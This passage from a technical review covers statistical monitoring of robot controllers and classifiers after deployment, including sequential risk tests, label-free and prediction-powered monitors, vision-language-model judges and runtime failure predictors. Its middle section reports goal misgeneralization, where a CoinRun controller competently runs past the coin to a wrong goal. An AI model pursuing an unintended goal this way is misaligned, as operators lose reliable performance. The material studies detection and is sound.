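Farid and colleagues also offer a version based on confidence intervals, which can return three answers: performance has fallen, it has not fallen, or the evidence is inconclusive. It limits both the rate of falsely reporting a decline and the rate of falsely reporting that there was none. In a safety-critical setting, the operator can require much stronger evidence to accept that performance has held up than to accept that it has fallen.

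### Mugs, bowls, obstacles and wind

Farid and colleagues first tested the method on a robot arm that picks up mugs using a depth image from an overhead camera. An attempt cost 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without its palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. They trained on 500 simulated mugs and report a limit of 0.10 on the expected cost. (By the formula above, the margin alone would be at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so the figure presumably comes from a tighter version of the limit.)

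With bowls in place of mugs, the monitor detected the decline after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. It raised no alarm over new mugs. When the mugs were spread over increasingly large areas, it raised an alarm in simulation once their positions spanned 0.4 m, but only at 0.5 m on the real arm, with ten mugs per setting.

The second task was to steer a small drone between cylindrical obstacles using a depth image. The penalty depends on how close the drone comes to an obstacle. In the main simulations, it is 0 if the drone stays at least half a metre away and rises to 1 at contact. For each level of difficulty, Farid and colleagues drew 2,000 sets of ten environments. They compared their monitor with two novelty detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which use the network's output scores.

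One test used environments with four randomly placed obstacles, where the expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. The two novelty detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, still flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of environments, while the cost-based monitor flagged 0.1%. The novelty detectors also raised alarms in environments much easier than those in training.

For the opposite case, they flew the real drone in wind from a fan, at speeds of up to about 5 m/s. The obstacles followed the same distribution as in training, and the controller received only a depth image, which doesn't show wind. A novelty detector that depends on the controller's output for a single image would therefore have no change to detect. The cost-based monitor's confidence that performance had declined rose with the wind speed, and with the fan at full strength the monitor raised an alarm after ten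 flights.

These two results are the clearest experimental evidence so far that unfamiliar inputs and falling performance are distinct. They show less clearly how well the monitor detects moderate declines. With ten environments, the average cost must exceed the limit by 0.39 to reach a p-value of 0.05, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate is unsurprising when the cost has hardly changed. The novelty detectors flagged more sets than the cost-based monitor did when the cost had risen only slightly.

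The real drone also flew a harder course, with narrower gaps between obstacles. After ten flights the p-value was at most 0.19, which means the average cost exceeded the limit by about 0.29. An excess that large would matter to most operators, but it was not enough to trigger an alarm.

### Tests that stay valid at every step

Farid and colleagues' p-value applies to a batch whose size is chosen in advance. An operator who recalculates it after every flight and stops at the first value below 0.05 could get false alarms more than 5% of the time, because each test adds another chance of one, as with the 4,000 tests on HalfCheetah. Farid and colleagues list flight-by-flight monitoring as future work.

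The risk monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas solves this problem for any loss with a known maximum and minimum. Engineers use data from normal conditions to calculate an upper limit on the original expected loss. After each new outcome, the monitor calculates a lower limit on the average expected loss since deployment, and it raises an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. The lower limits come from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If the true loss never exceeds the tolerated level, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however often anyone checks the monitor.

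To show why this is necessary, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly applied an ordinary confidence limit designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they checked it after every new observation, the share of runs with at least one error soon rose well above 10%. Splitting the 10% over the checks restores the guarantee but wastes data. For example, if each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets less than a thousandth of the total. With this rule, the limits did not get tighter as more data came in.

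The monitor separates harmful shifts from harmless ones in tests on image classifiers. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10 percentage points of extra error, and then blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them sideways. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently made the network fail, and the only one that consistently set off the alarm, though it seems the least harmful to a human eye.

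For a controller, each episode can serve as one outcome, with its return rescaled to between 0 and 1. The main practical difficulty is collecting enough episodes. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference cases, which put the upper limit about 0.025 above the measured loss. With 100 reference flights, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.14, and the monitor can't detect any decline smaller than that margin plus the tolerance.

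Their guarantee also requires outcomes to be independent, which is doubtful for ten flights on the same windy afternoon. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement. They also test the current expected loss rather than the average since deployment, so a long good record no longer changes what counts as harmful.

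Their test works like a series of bets. Suppose the operator accepts a failure rate of at most 10%. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is higher. One fair bet doubles the money after each failure and takes away a ninth of it after each success. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the money stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the rate is lower, the money shrinks on average. So if the rate is at most 10%, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

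Five failures in a row would be enough, since they turn 1 unit into 32. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the money reaches 20 units after just over 70 episodes on average. This is fewer than the 150 attempts in the table, even though the operator can check the result after every episode. However, the bet in this example is the best one for a failure rate of 20%, and nobody would know that rate beforehand. Timans and colleagues adjust the size of each bet to the losses observed so far.

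Evidence of good performance can slow these tests. After 20 successes in a row, the gambler has 0.095 units left and needs eight consecutive failures to reach 20 units, instead of five. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem with adaptive bets, staking nothing while the average loss is below the limit. But the average then takes time to rise, so their analysis still gives a longer delay if the change comes later. They shorten the delay by calculating the bets from a sliding window of recent outcomes, but this makes the test more sensitive to runs of bad luck.

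In one experiment, a classifier was trained on 11 years of satellite images and run on images from the next five years, as land use changed. The paper's test had the shortest delays among the tests with a valid limit on false alarms. A plain running average of the losses reacted sooner but raised some alarms too early.

Another way to handle a late change is to start a new test at every episode and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Lorden that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α episodes. Setting α = 0.001 for each test therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 episodes. In the betting example, the money would then have to reach 1,000, which takes ten failures in a row instead of five.

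*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats a harmful shift as a change at an unknown time, and gives a method whose expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to models that keep adapting after deployment, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adapts the same test to cases with few true labels. Most experiments in this line of work use classifiers and other predictors, so there is little evidence yet on how quickly these tests would detect a decline in a robot's performance.

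### The cost of waiting for failures

The main objection to all these tests is that they can react only after something has gone wrong. Even when every attempt fails, Farid and colleagues' rule needs two failures to reach a p-value of 0.05, and the betting example needs five. This is acceptable for a robot arm that drops bowls but not for a passenger aircraft. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing predicted costs, so that the robot might not have to fail first.

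The objection is weaker if the cost also counts near misses. In the obstacle course, a drone that passes 10 cm from an obstacle incurs a cost of 0.8 without touching anything. With a limit of 0.10, four such flights give a p-value of at most 0.02. Rewards at every step also help, since the monitor can detect a decline before the episode ends. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor's monitor ran its tests every 25 steps.

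The choice of reward also determines whether a monitor can detect a hidden fault. A drone that has lost 40% of its thrust may still hover exactly on target because its controller compensates with a higher command. A reward that measures only distance from the target would then stay at its normal level until a gust arrives that the drone can't resist. Pan and colleagues' hovering reward also penalizes commands that differ from the normal hover thrust, so the same fault would lower the reward at every step, and a monitor could detect it in still air.

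Near misses and extra effort don't precede every failure, though. If a propeller breaks off, the drone may hit the ground before the monitor has collected enough low rewards to raise an alarm.

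## When the reward has changed or cannot be observed

A test on rewards can reliably detect poor performance only if the reward reflects the current standard of success. That standard may have changed since engineers wrote the reward, or the machine may be unable to measure success at all.

### A robot that has become too loud

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has learned to carry medicines quickly. Each delivery earns 10 points minus 1 for every minute it takes. The robot usually needs 4 minutes, so it scores 6. Then the hospital decides that quiet matters more than speed. A delivery now earns 10 points minus 1 for every decibel above 45, and the robot drives at 52 decibels, so it scores 3.

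The corridors, the readings and the robot's movements are the same as before, so, as with the forklifts in the warehouse, no monitor that uses only observations and actions can detect the drop. A monitor that tracks the old reward can't detect it either, because the robot still scores 6 under the old rule.

To detect the drop, a monitor needs the new rule and a measurement of what the rule refers to, in this case noise. If the robot has always carried a microphone, engineers can apply the new rule to old recordings on the day the hospital announces it. The controller and the dynamics haven't changed, so those recordings still show how the robot behaves. If there are no recordings, the engineers would have to measure the noise on some new trips.

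A change in the reward is harder to detect if nobody announces it. For example, the ward may fill up with light sleepers. The information then has to come from people, through complaints, ratings or a nurse who keeps switching the robot off.

Hospitals have the same problem with diagnostic software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists new medical guidelines among the causes of concept drift, its term for concept shift. The paper argues that hospitals should run two separate statistical tests, one for a change in the data and one for a fall in performance beyond a stated tolerance. The performance test and any test for concept drift both need true labels from after deployment. The paper cites a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration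 had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Lost skill or the wrong goal

A worn wheel could cause the same drop in the delivery robot's score. If it slows each delivery to 7 minutes, the robot scores 3 by the old rule. The return only adds up rewards, so it can't distinguish a robot that has become worse at its task from one that does the old task as well as ever. Other measurements can:

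| Situation | Minutes | Decibels | Score by the current rule | Score by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 52 | 6 | 6 |
| Worn wheel | 7 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| New rule about noise | 4 | 52 | 3 | 6 |

An operator who changes the reward should therefore keep computing the old one. If the robot scores low on the new reward but not on the old one, it can still do the original task.

A controller can also competently pursue the wrong goal when nobody has changed the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the platform game CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the controller still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They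 call this goal misgeneralization, in which a controller remains capable but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward.

The return is zero whether the controller dies on the way or runs past the coin, so Langosco and colleagues counted these outcomes separately. They classed dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

Counting coins alone can be misleading, because a controller that ignores them will still hit some by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard controller collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline controller collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the standard controller's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

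The controller's own value estimates were no better a guide. They come from a second network, the critic, which the training algorithm trains to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A monitor that used the critic in place of the reward would therefore have rated a run past the coin as a success.

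### Tests that reveal the goal

Langosco and colleagues also tried a more general test, which compares two explanations of a recorded path. The first is that the controller is heading for some goal, and the test averages the probability of the path over many possible goals. The second is that the controller follows a fixed rule without a goal, and the test averages over many such rules. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a controller was goal-directed, both for one that always found the goal and for one that went to where the goal used to be. For a controller that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.067.

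When reward is low, a high probability therefore suggests a wrong goal, and a low probability suggests a lack of skill. The test is hard to use outside such small worlds because someone has to specify in advance how likely each possible goal is, and the calculation soon becomes too large.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler measurement. They trained 108 controllers to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. Then they placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the controller reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

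1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the controllers had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though training had never required them to choose. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so the most recent reward doesn't fully determine which goal a controller pursues.

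Engineers could use the same procedure when a controller's return has fallen. A controller that consistently goes to the wrong object probably has the wrong goal, while one that often runs out of time before reaching either object probably lacks the skill.

A person can sometimes find the problem before deployment by reading the controller. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains controllers that are decision trees, so a person can follow each decision. In one task, the goal and a strip of lava never moved during training, and the tree showed that the controller had learned a solution for that layout only. It got stuck when either moved. The work describes this as goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues would count getting stuck as a failure of capability, so the distinction is not always clear.

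### Why training doesn't reveal a wrong goal

A wrong goal can survive training because pursuing it there reduces the return very little. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made this precise for returns scaled to between 0 and 1. They call a level "distinguishing" if a controller can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible return by more than C. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share in deployment. If α is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the best return, a controller that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal in training, and its return in deployment can fall short of the best possible by more than βC.

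For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best return. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the shortfall can exceed 0.72. A high reference return is therefore weak evidence that the controller has learned the intended goal.

More varied training helps prevent goal misgeneralization. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the controller to find coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the controller falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their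 experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always prevent it. The method needs a reliable reward in the levels where the intended goal and other goals call for different behavior, and it can't prepare a controller for a standard introduced after training.

### Detecting a decline without labels

Many machines have no reward to monitor after training. The equivalent in supervised learning is a classifier whose predictions can't be checked against true labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for this case, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It estimates how strongly other classifiers that fit the training data could disagree with the deployed one.

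The method has three steps. First, engineers train a classifier whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set. The average prediction is the classifier's answer, and samples from the distribution give alternative answers.

The second step measures ordinary disagreement. The program draws a batch of m inputs from normal data that it did not use for training and generates K alternative sets of answers for the batch. For each set, it computes the share of inputs on which the set differs from the classifier's answers, then keeps the highest share. If m is 20, K is 3, and the sets differ from the classifier on 2, 1 and 3 inputs, the result is 3/20, or 0.15. The program repeats this for many batches and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the results, such as the 90th for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

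After deployment, the monitor computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if that number reaches the threshold. It doesn't need labels or the original training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the classifier's accuracy was known to fall: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard image set, and tissue slides from other hospitals. The table shows the share of batches in which D3M raised an alarm, alongside results for Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data and further training during deployment.

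| Data | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Heart patients | 20 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Heart patients | 50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| New image set | 10 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| New image set | 20 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| New image set | 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

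D3M's results on the heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for batches of 50. Its results were more encouraging with a classifier that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the classifier on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from later half-years. The patients changed over time but accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the classifier on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, accuracy did fall, and D3M and all the other methods tested detected the change.

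### What D3M assumes

The theory behind D3M covers an idealized version with two classes. It assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent and that the rule linking inputs to correct labels has not changed. Under these assumptions, a fall in accuracy always means that the true rule, which is itself a classifier that fits the training data, disagrees with the deployed classifier more than before.

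Greater disagreement does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition under which it would, but no real shift can satisfy it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error allowance and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree form one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. An alarm from D3M therefore means only that the training data can't rule out a fall in accuracy. The evidence that alarms usually coincide with real declines comes from the experiments.

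D3M can also miss real declines. If the deployed classifier was poor to begin with, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on normal data that the maximum disagreement doesn't rise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor receives.

A controller trained by imitation resembles a classifier, with the expert's action as the label, so engineers could apply D3M to it. They would first have to account for dependence between successive observations, for example by calibrating the monitor on whole episodes flown by the controller itself, as Greenberg and Mannor did for rewards. They would also need to relate disagreement to return, because two versions of a controller may choose different actions that are equally safe.

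The assumption that the rule has not changed is harder to replace. With a weak motor, the thrust the expert would have chosen in training is no longer right for a familiar observation, but the alternative versions will still agree on it, as ensembles do. The same is true of the delivery robot after the hospital's decision. D3M is therefore best suited to new situations in which the old answers are still correct.

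### A few true labels and many predicted ones

If people can check some of the outcomes, a monitor can drop the assumption of an unchanged rule. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to predict the missing labels, then corrects its errors with the few true ones. At each step the estimated loss is

average true loss on the checked cases + η × (average predicted loss on the unchecked cases − average predicted loss on the checked cases),

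where η controls how much the estimate relies on predictions.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 160 trips a day. A model classes 18 of 150 trips (12%) as failures. Staff check the other 10 and find 2 failures (20%), while the model classes only 1 of those 10 (10%) as a failure. With η = 1, the estimated failure rate is 20% + 12% − 10% = 22%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, because any systematic error in the model appears in both the 12% and the 10% and cancels.

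The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between true and predicted losses. With n checked and N unchecked cases, the best choice of η reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ² / (1 + n/N). If ρ is 0, the best η is 0 and the predictions have no effect. The program estimates η from earlier data, then applies a test that stays valid at every step, such as the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

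The experiments used 1 checked and 15 unchecked cases per step and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. In one, the noise in a stream of images increased gradually, and the classifier's average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the true labels. A test without true labels raised no alarm. In another, a language model received harder questions from step 200, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with true labels alone. Better predictions led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and step 509 when a much smaller model did.

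The gains are useful but moderate, and the paper leaves testing on robots to future work. For a controller, each case would again have to be a whole episode, because one action changes the situations that follow. The method also assumes that the cases in each step are independent and that the checked ones come from the same distribution as the rest. Staff would therefore have to randomly choose which trips to check, rather than investigate only the crashes. Trips by one robot on the same day are hardly independent, so it would be safer to combine trips by different robots.

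Another advantage is that people can judge by the current standard. If staff count noisy trips as failures, the estimated failure rate rises after the hospital's decision, even though the robot moves as it did before.

### Vision-language models as judges

Checking episodes by hand is slow, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The model receives a recording of the episode and the instruction given to the robot, and outputs whether the robot succeeded. This output can then replace the missing reward.

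*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these verdicts are. It used 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, and kept the original collectors' outcome labels. The attempts included 1,176 failures, about three quarters of which were not staged or constructed. It scored 13 models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

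The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.75. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and each did worse than the general model its developers started from, some only slightly. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The models' performance as judges depended mainly on what they had to see. They did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, none scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

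Navasardyan and colleagues also read one model's written reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. In one case, an apple fell before it reached a bowl, but the model described it as clearly visible inside. Other models had the opposite bias. In one set, RoboFAC-7B classified all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of their test cases were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored about as well.

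### Guardian

The specialist models may have performed poorly partly because they lacked varied examples of failure. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by altering successful attempts. In simulation, they changed the robot's actions, for example by keeping the gripper open. With real recordings, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the video, or replaced the final image with the first, as though nothing had happened. They then trained an existing vision-language model on the resulting set of over 36,000 successes and failures, which covered both plans and actions.

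On three sets of real attempts that were not in its training data, Guardian judged 86%, 77% and 85% of actions correctly, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. In Navasardyan and colleagues' wider test, Guardian scored 0.627 and the model it was trained from scored 0.629. Without the two data sources created by Guardian's developers, Guardian scored 0.596 and the original model 0.639. The training seems to have helped mainly on data similar to the training data.

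Pacaud and colleagues also let the judge decide when a robot should try again. In ten simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 45% without a judge to 54% with Guardian. On a real arm they ran three tasks, 20 times each in normal conditions and 20 times each while a person moved or swapped the objects. The totals were:

| Judge | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
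|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Vision-language model without extra training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained judge helped when most attempts were failing, but it made the robot perform worse in normal conditions. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor ability to distinguish success from failure. A false report of failure can interrupt an attempt that was going well, and more attempts go well in normal conditions.

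### How a judge's errors reach the monitor

A monitor that tracks verdicts instead of outcomes inherits the judge's errors. Let q be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge recognizes, and f the share of successes that it wrongly classes as failures. The failure rate that the monitor receives is

qs + (1 − q)f.

Suppose a judge labels a fraction s = 0.64 of failed episodes and f = 0.10 of successful episodes as failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If the true failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the reported rate rises only from 15.4% to 20.8%. The reported change is the true change multiplied by s − f, here 0.54, and the monitor needs about four times as many episodes to detect it as it would with error-free labels. With a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the factor is 0.2 and the monitor needs roughly 30 times as many. If the judge always answers "failure",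 the factor is 0 and the monitor cannot detect a decline from its verdicts.

Constant errors only slow the monitor down, provided that engineers set its threshold using the judge's verdicts on normal episodes. Errors that change after deployment are more serious:

| Situation | True failure rate | s | f | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 0.64 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Robot worse | 20% | 0.64 | 0.10 | 20.8% |
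| New lighting confuses the judge | 10% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 24.4% |
| Robot worse, failures harder to see | 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 16.0% |

In the third row, the robot works as well as before, but the reported failure rate rises more than it does when the robot's failures double. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore cause false alarms even in a monitor that tracks outcomes, because the judge also has to interpret those inputs. In the last row, the monitor would almost certainly miss the decline in performance.

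Checking some episodes by hand and applying the prediction-powered correction removes both problems on average. But the judge's verdicts then save less hand-checking than one might expect from how many there are. With the judge in the first row and 15 unchecked episodes for each checked one, the formula above gives a 19% reduction in variance, which checking 23% more episodes by hand would also achieve.

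### When the data cannot decide

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new wing of the hospital, where carpet changes both the camera images and the way the wheels respond. The rooms behind the closed doors could be empty offices, where the robot's noise harms nobody, or they could hold patients trying to sleep. The robot's cameras, motors and clock would record the same data in either case.

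When a harmful and a harmless change give a monitor's data the same probability distribution, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever its method and however long it runs. For example, if it has a 5% probability of raising an alarm after the harmless change, it has the same probability of raising one after the harmful change.

An assumption linking the data to the outcome can get around this limit only by ruling out one of the two versions. D3M assumes that the correct answers have not changed. The label-free test that missed the decline in the image experiment assumes that the deployed model's errors follow a known relation to its confidence. Neither assumption can be checked with unlabelled data alone.

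Labels make such an assumption unnecessary. If nurses ask patients on randomly chosen nights whether the robot woke them, the answers will differ between the two versions, and the hospital can apply the tests for falling performance to those answers.

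## Predicting failure while the robot is still acting

Most tests on rewards and outcomes need several failed episodes before they raise an alarm, which is too late to stop a robot arm from dropping a stack of plates. A failure predictor runs during the episode. At each step, it uses what the robot has recorded so far to predict whether the episode will fail if the controller continues. Its alarm is useful only if it leaves time to stop the robot or hand control to a person.

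A failure prediction made while the robot is acting concerns a single episode. A controller that succeeds in 90% of episodes still fails in the rest, and a good predictor should raise an alarm during those episodes, even though the controller has not become less competent.

### Controllers that plan several actions at a time

Most of this research concerns robot arms that learned by imitation. Their controllers usually output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first few actions, then the controller plans a new chunk from the latest camera images. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), the controller π0 plans 50 actions and executes 5 before planning again, so each chunk overlaps the next by 45 actions.

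People demonstrate the same task in different ways. Some reach around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the average of the two paths would hit it. Engineers therefore often use generative models, which turn random noise into an action chunk. For the same image, such a model can produce a path to the left from one noise sample and a path to the right from the next.

π0 is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs actions. One VLA can attempt many tasks, so a predictor that works for only one of them is of limited use.

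### Consistency between successive plans

When a robot is performing well, the actions it planned a moment ago should roughly match the ones it plans now. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a score called STAC, part of a monitor named Sentinel. At each planning step, STAC samples many chunks, which are short sequences of planned actions. It then takes the time steps that these chunks share with the previous step's chunks and compares the two distributions of actions. It compares distributions because two single samples can differ widely when going left and going right would both work. STAC adds up the differences over the episode and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful episodes, so STAC needs no examples of failure.

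In the simulated Close Box task, two mobile robot arms have to close a box. When Agia and colleagues changed the box's size and proportions, the controller succeeded 41% of the time. A novelty detector that used the controller's own image features caught every failure but also flagged every success. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 7% of the successes.

STAC misses failures in which the robot moves steadily but does the wrong thing, such as putting an object down in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress from video. This raised the share caught to 93%, but it also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

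Another weakness of a running total is that it grows with the length of the episode. Suppose every planning step adds about 1 to the total, successful episodes take 20 steps, and the threshold is 24. A robot that gets stuck will pass the threshold at step 25, however consistent its plans are. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that totals of this kind detected failed episodes mainly because those episodes were longer. They recommend summing the score over a recent window instead.

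### Novelty combined with uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues' predictor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the controller's actions are uncertain, both at once. To measure how unfamiliar an observation is, it feeds the controller's image features to two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on successful episodes to reproduce the first one's outputs. The second network should do this less accurately on unfamiliar images, so the distance between the two outputs is the score.

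FIPER's uncertainty score is the entropy of a batch of sampled plans. Suppose we divide the possible positions of the robot's hand into ten equal bins. If half the plans put the hand in the first bin and half in the last, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the plans are spread evenly over all ten bins, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. FIPER uses entropy rather than variance because the variance is larger in the first case, even though a clear choice between left and right is no cause for concern.

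FIPER learns from 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 per real one. In five tasks where Römer and colleagues changed the objects or their positions, it had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. FIPER can miss a failure that shows only one of the two signs it checks for, such as a confident mistake in an unfamiliar setting or hesitation in a familiar one.

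### Thresholds that change during an episode

A predictor's score often rises at difficult moments even in episodes that succeed, so many predictors use a threshold that varies over time. They usually set it by conformal prediction, whose guarantee here has to cover a whole episode.

Suppose that, across one set of successful episodes, a score averages 0.10 while a robot reaches for a cup, 0.40 while it grasps the cup and 0.20 while it puts the cup down. Engineers then record, for each of nine other successful episodes, the largest amount by which the score exceeded a stage's average during that stage. From smallest to largest, these excesses are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15.

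For a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, they add the eighth value, 0.13, to each average:

| Stage | Average score | Threshold | New episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Grasping | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Putting down | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The new episode triggers an alarm in the last stage, although its score was higher during the grasp. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during normal grasps would have missed it.

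If a new episode is successful and comes from the same conditions, its largest excess is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten episodes. It causes a false alarm only if it is one of the two largest, so the probability is at most 2/10. Because each excess is the largest over all stages, this bound covers the whole episode. If each of three independent stages had its own 20% limit instead, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. FIPER's best results used separate limits of this kind, which Römer and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER flagged only 16% of successes, but it caught 72% of failures and detected them later than with the separate limits.

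The number of calibration episodes limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. With ten episodes, even a threshold set at the largest excess guarantees only that the false-alarm probability is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues used a 5% setting for a real robot that pushes a chair, but they calibrated on ten successful episodes, which is too few to guarantee that rate.

Time-dependent thresholds also assume that episodes run to a similar schedule. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its episodes differ greatly in length, so the same second may fall during the grasp in one episode and after it in another.

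The guarantee weakens when deployment differs from calibration. Suppose new lighting adds 0.10 to every score without affecting how well the robot works. An episode now causes a false alarm if its original excess was above 0.03. Seven of the nine calibration episodes would have caused one, so the false-alarm rate is probably closer to 80% than to 20%. A change that lowers the scores would instead hide failures, which the bound does not limit anyway.

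### Classifiers on a controller's hidden states

If engineers have recordings of both failures and successes, they can train a classifier to tell them apart. *SAFE* (2025) does this with the hidden states of a VLA, the numbers that pass between its layers. A small network computes a failure score from the hidden state at each step, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction. Such a classifier can miss failures unlike any in its training data, and failures whose cause is not reflected in the VLA's hidden states.

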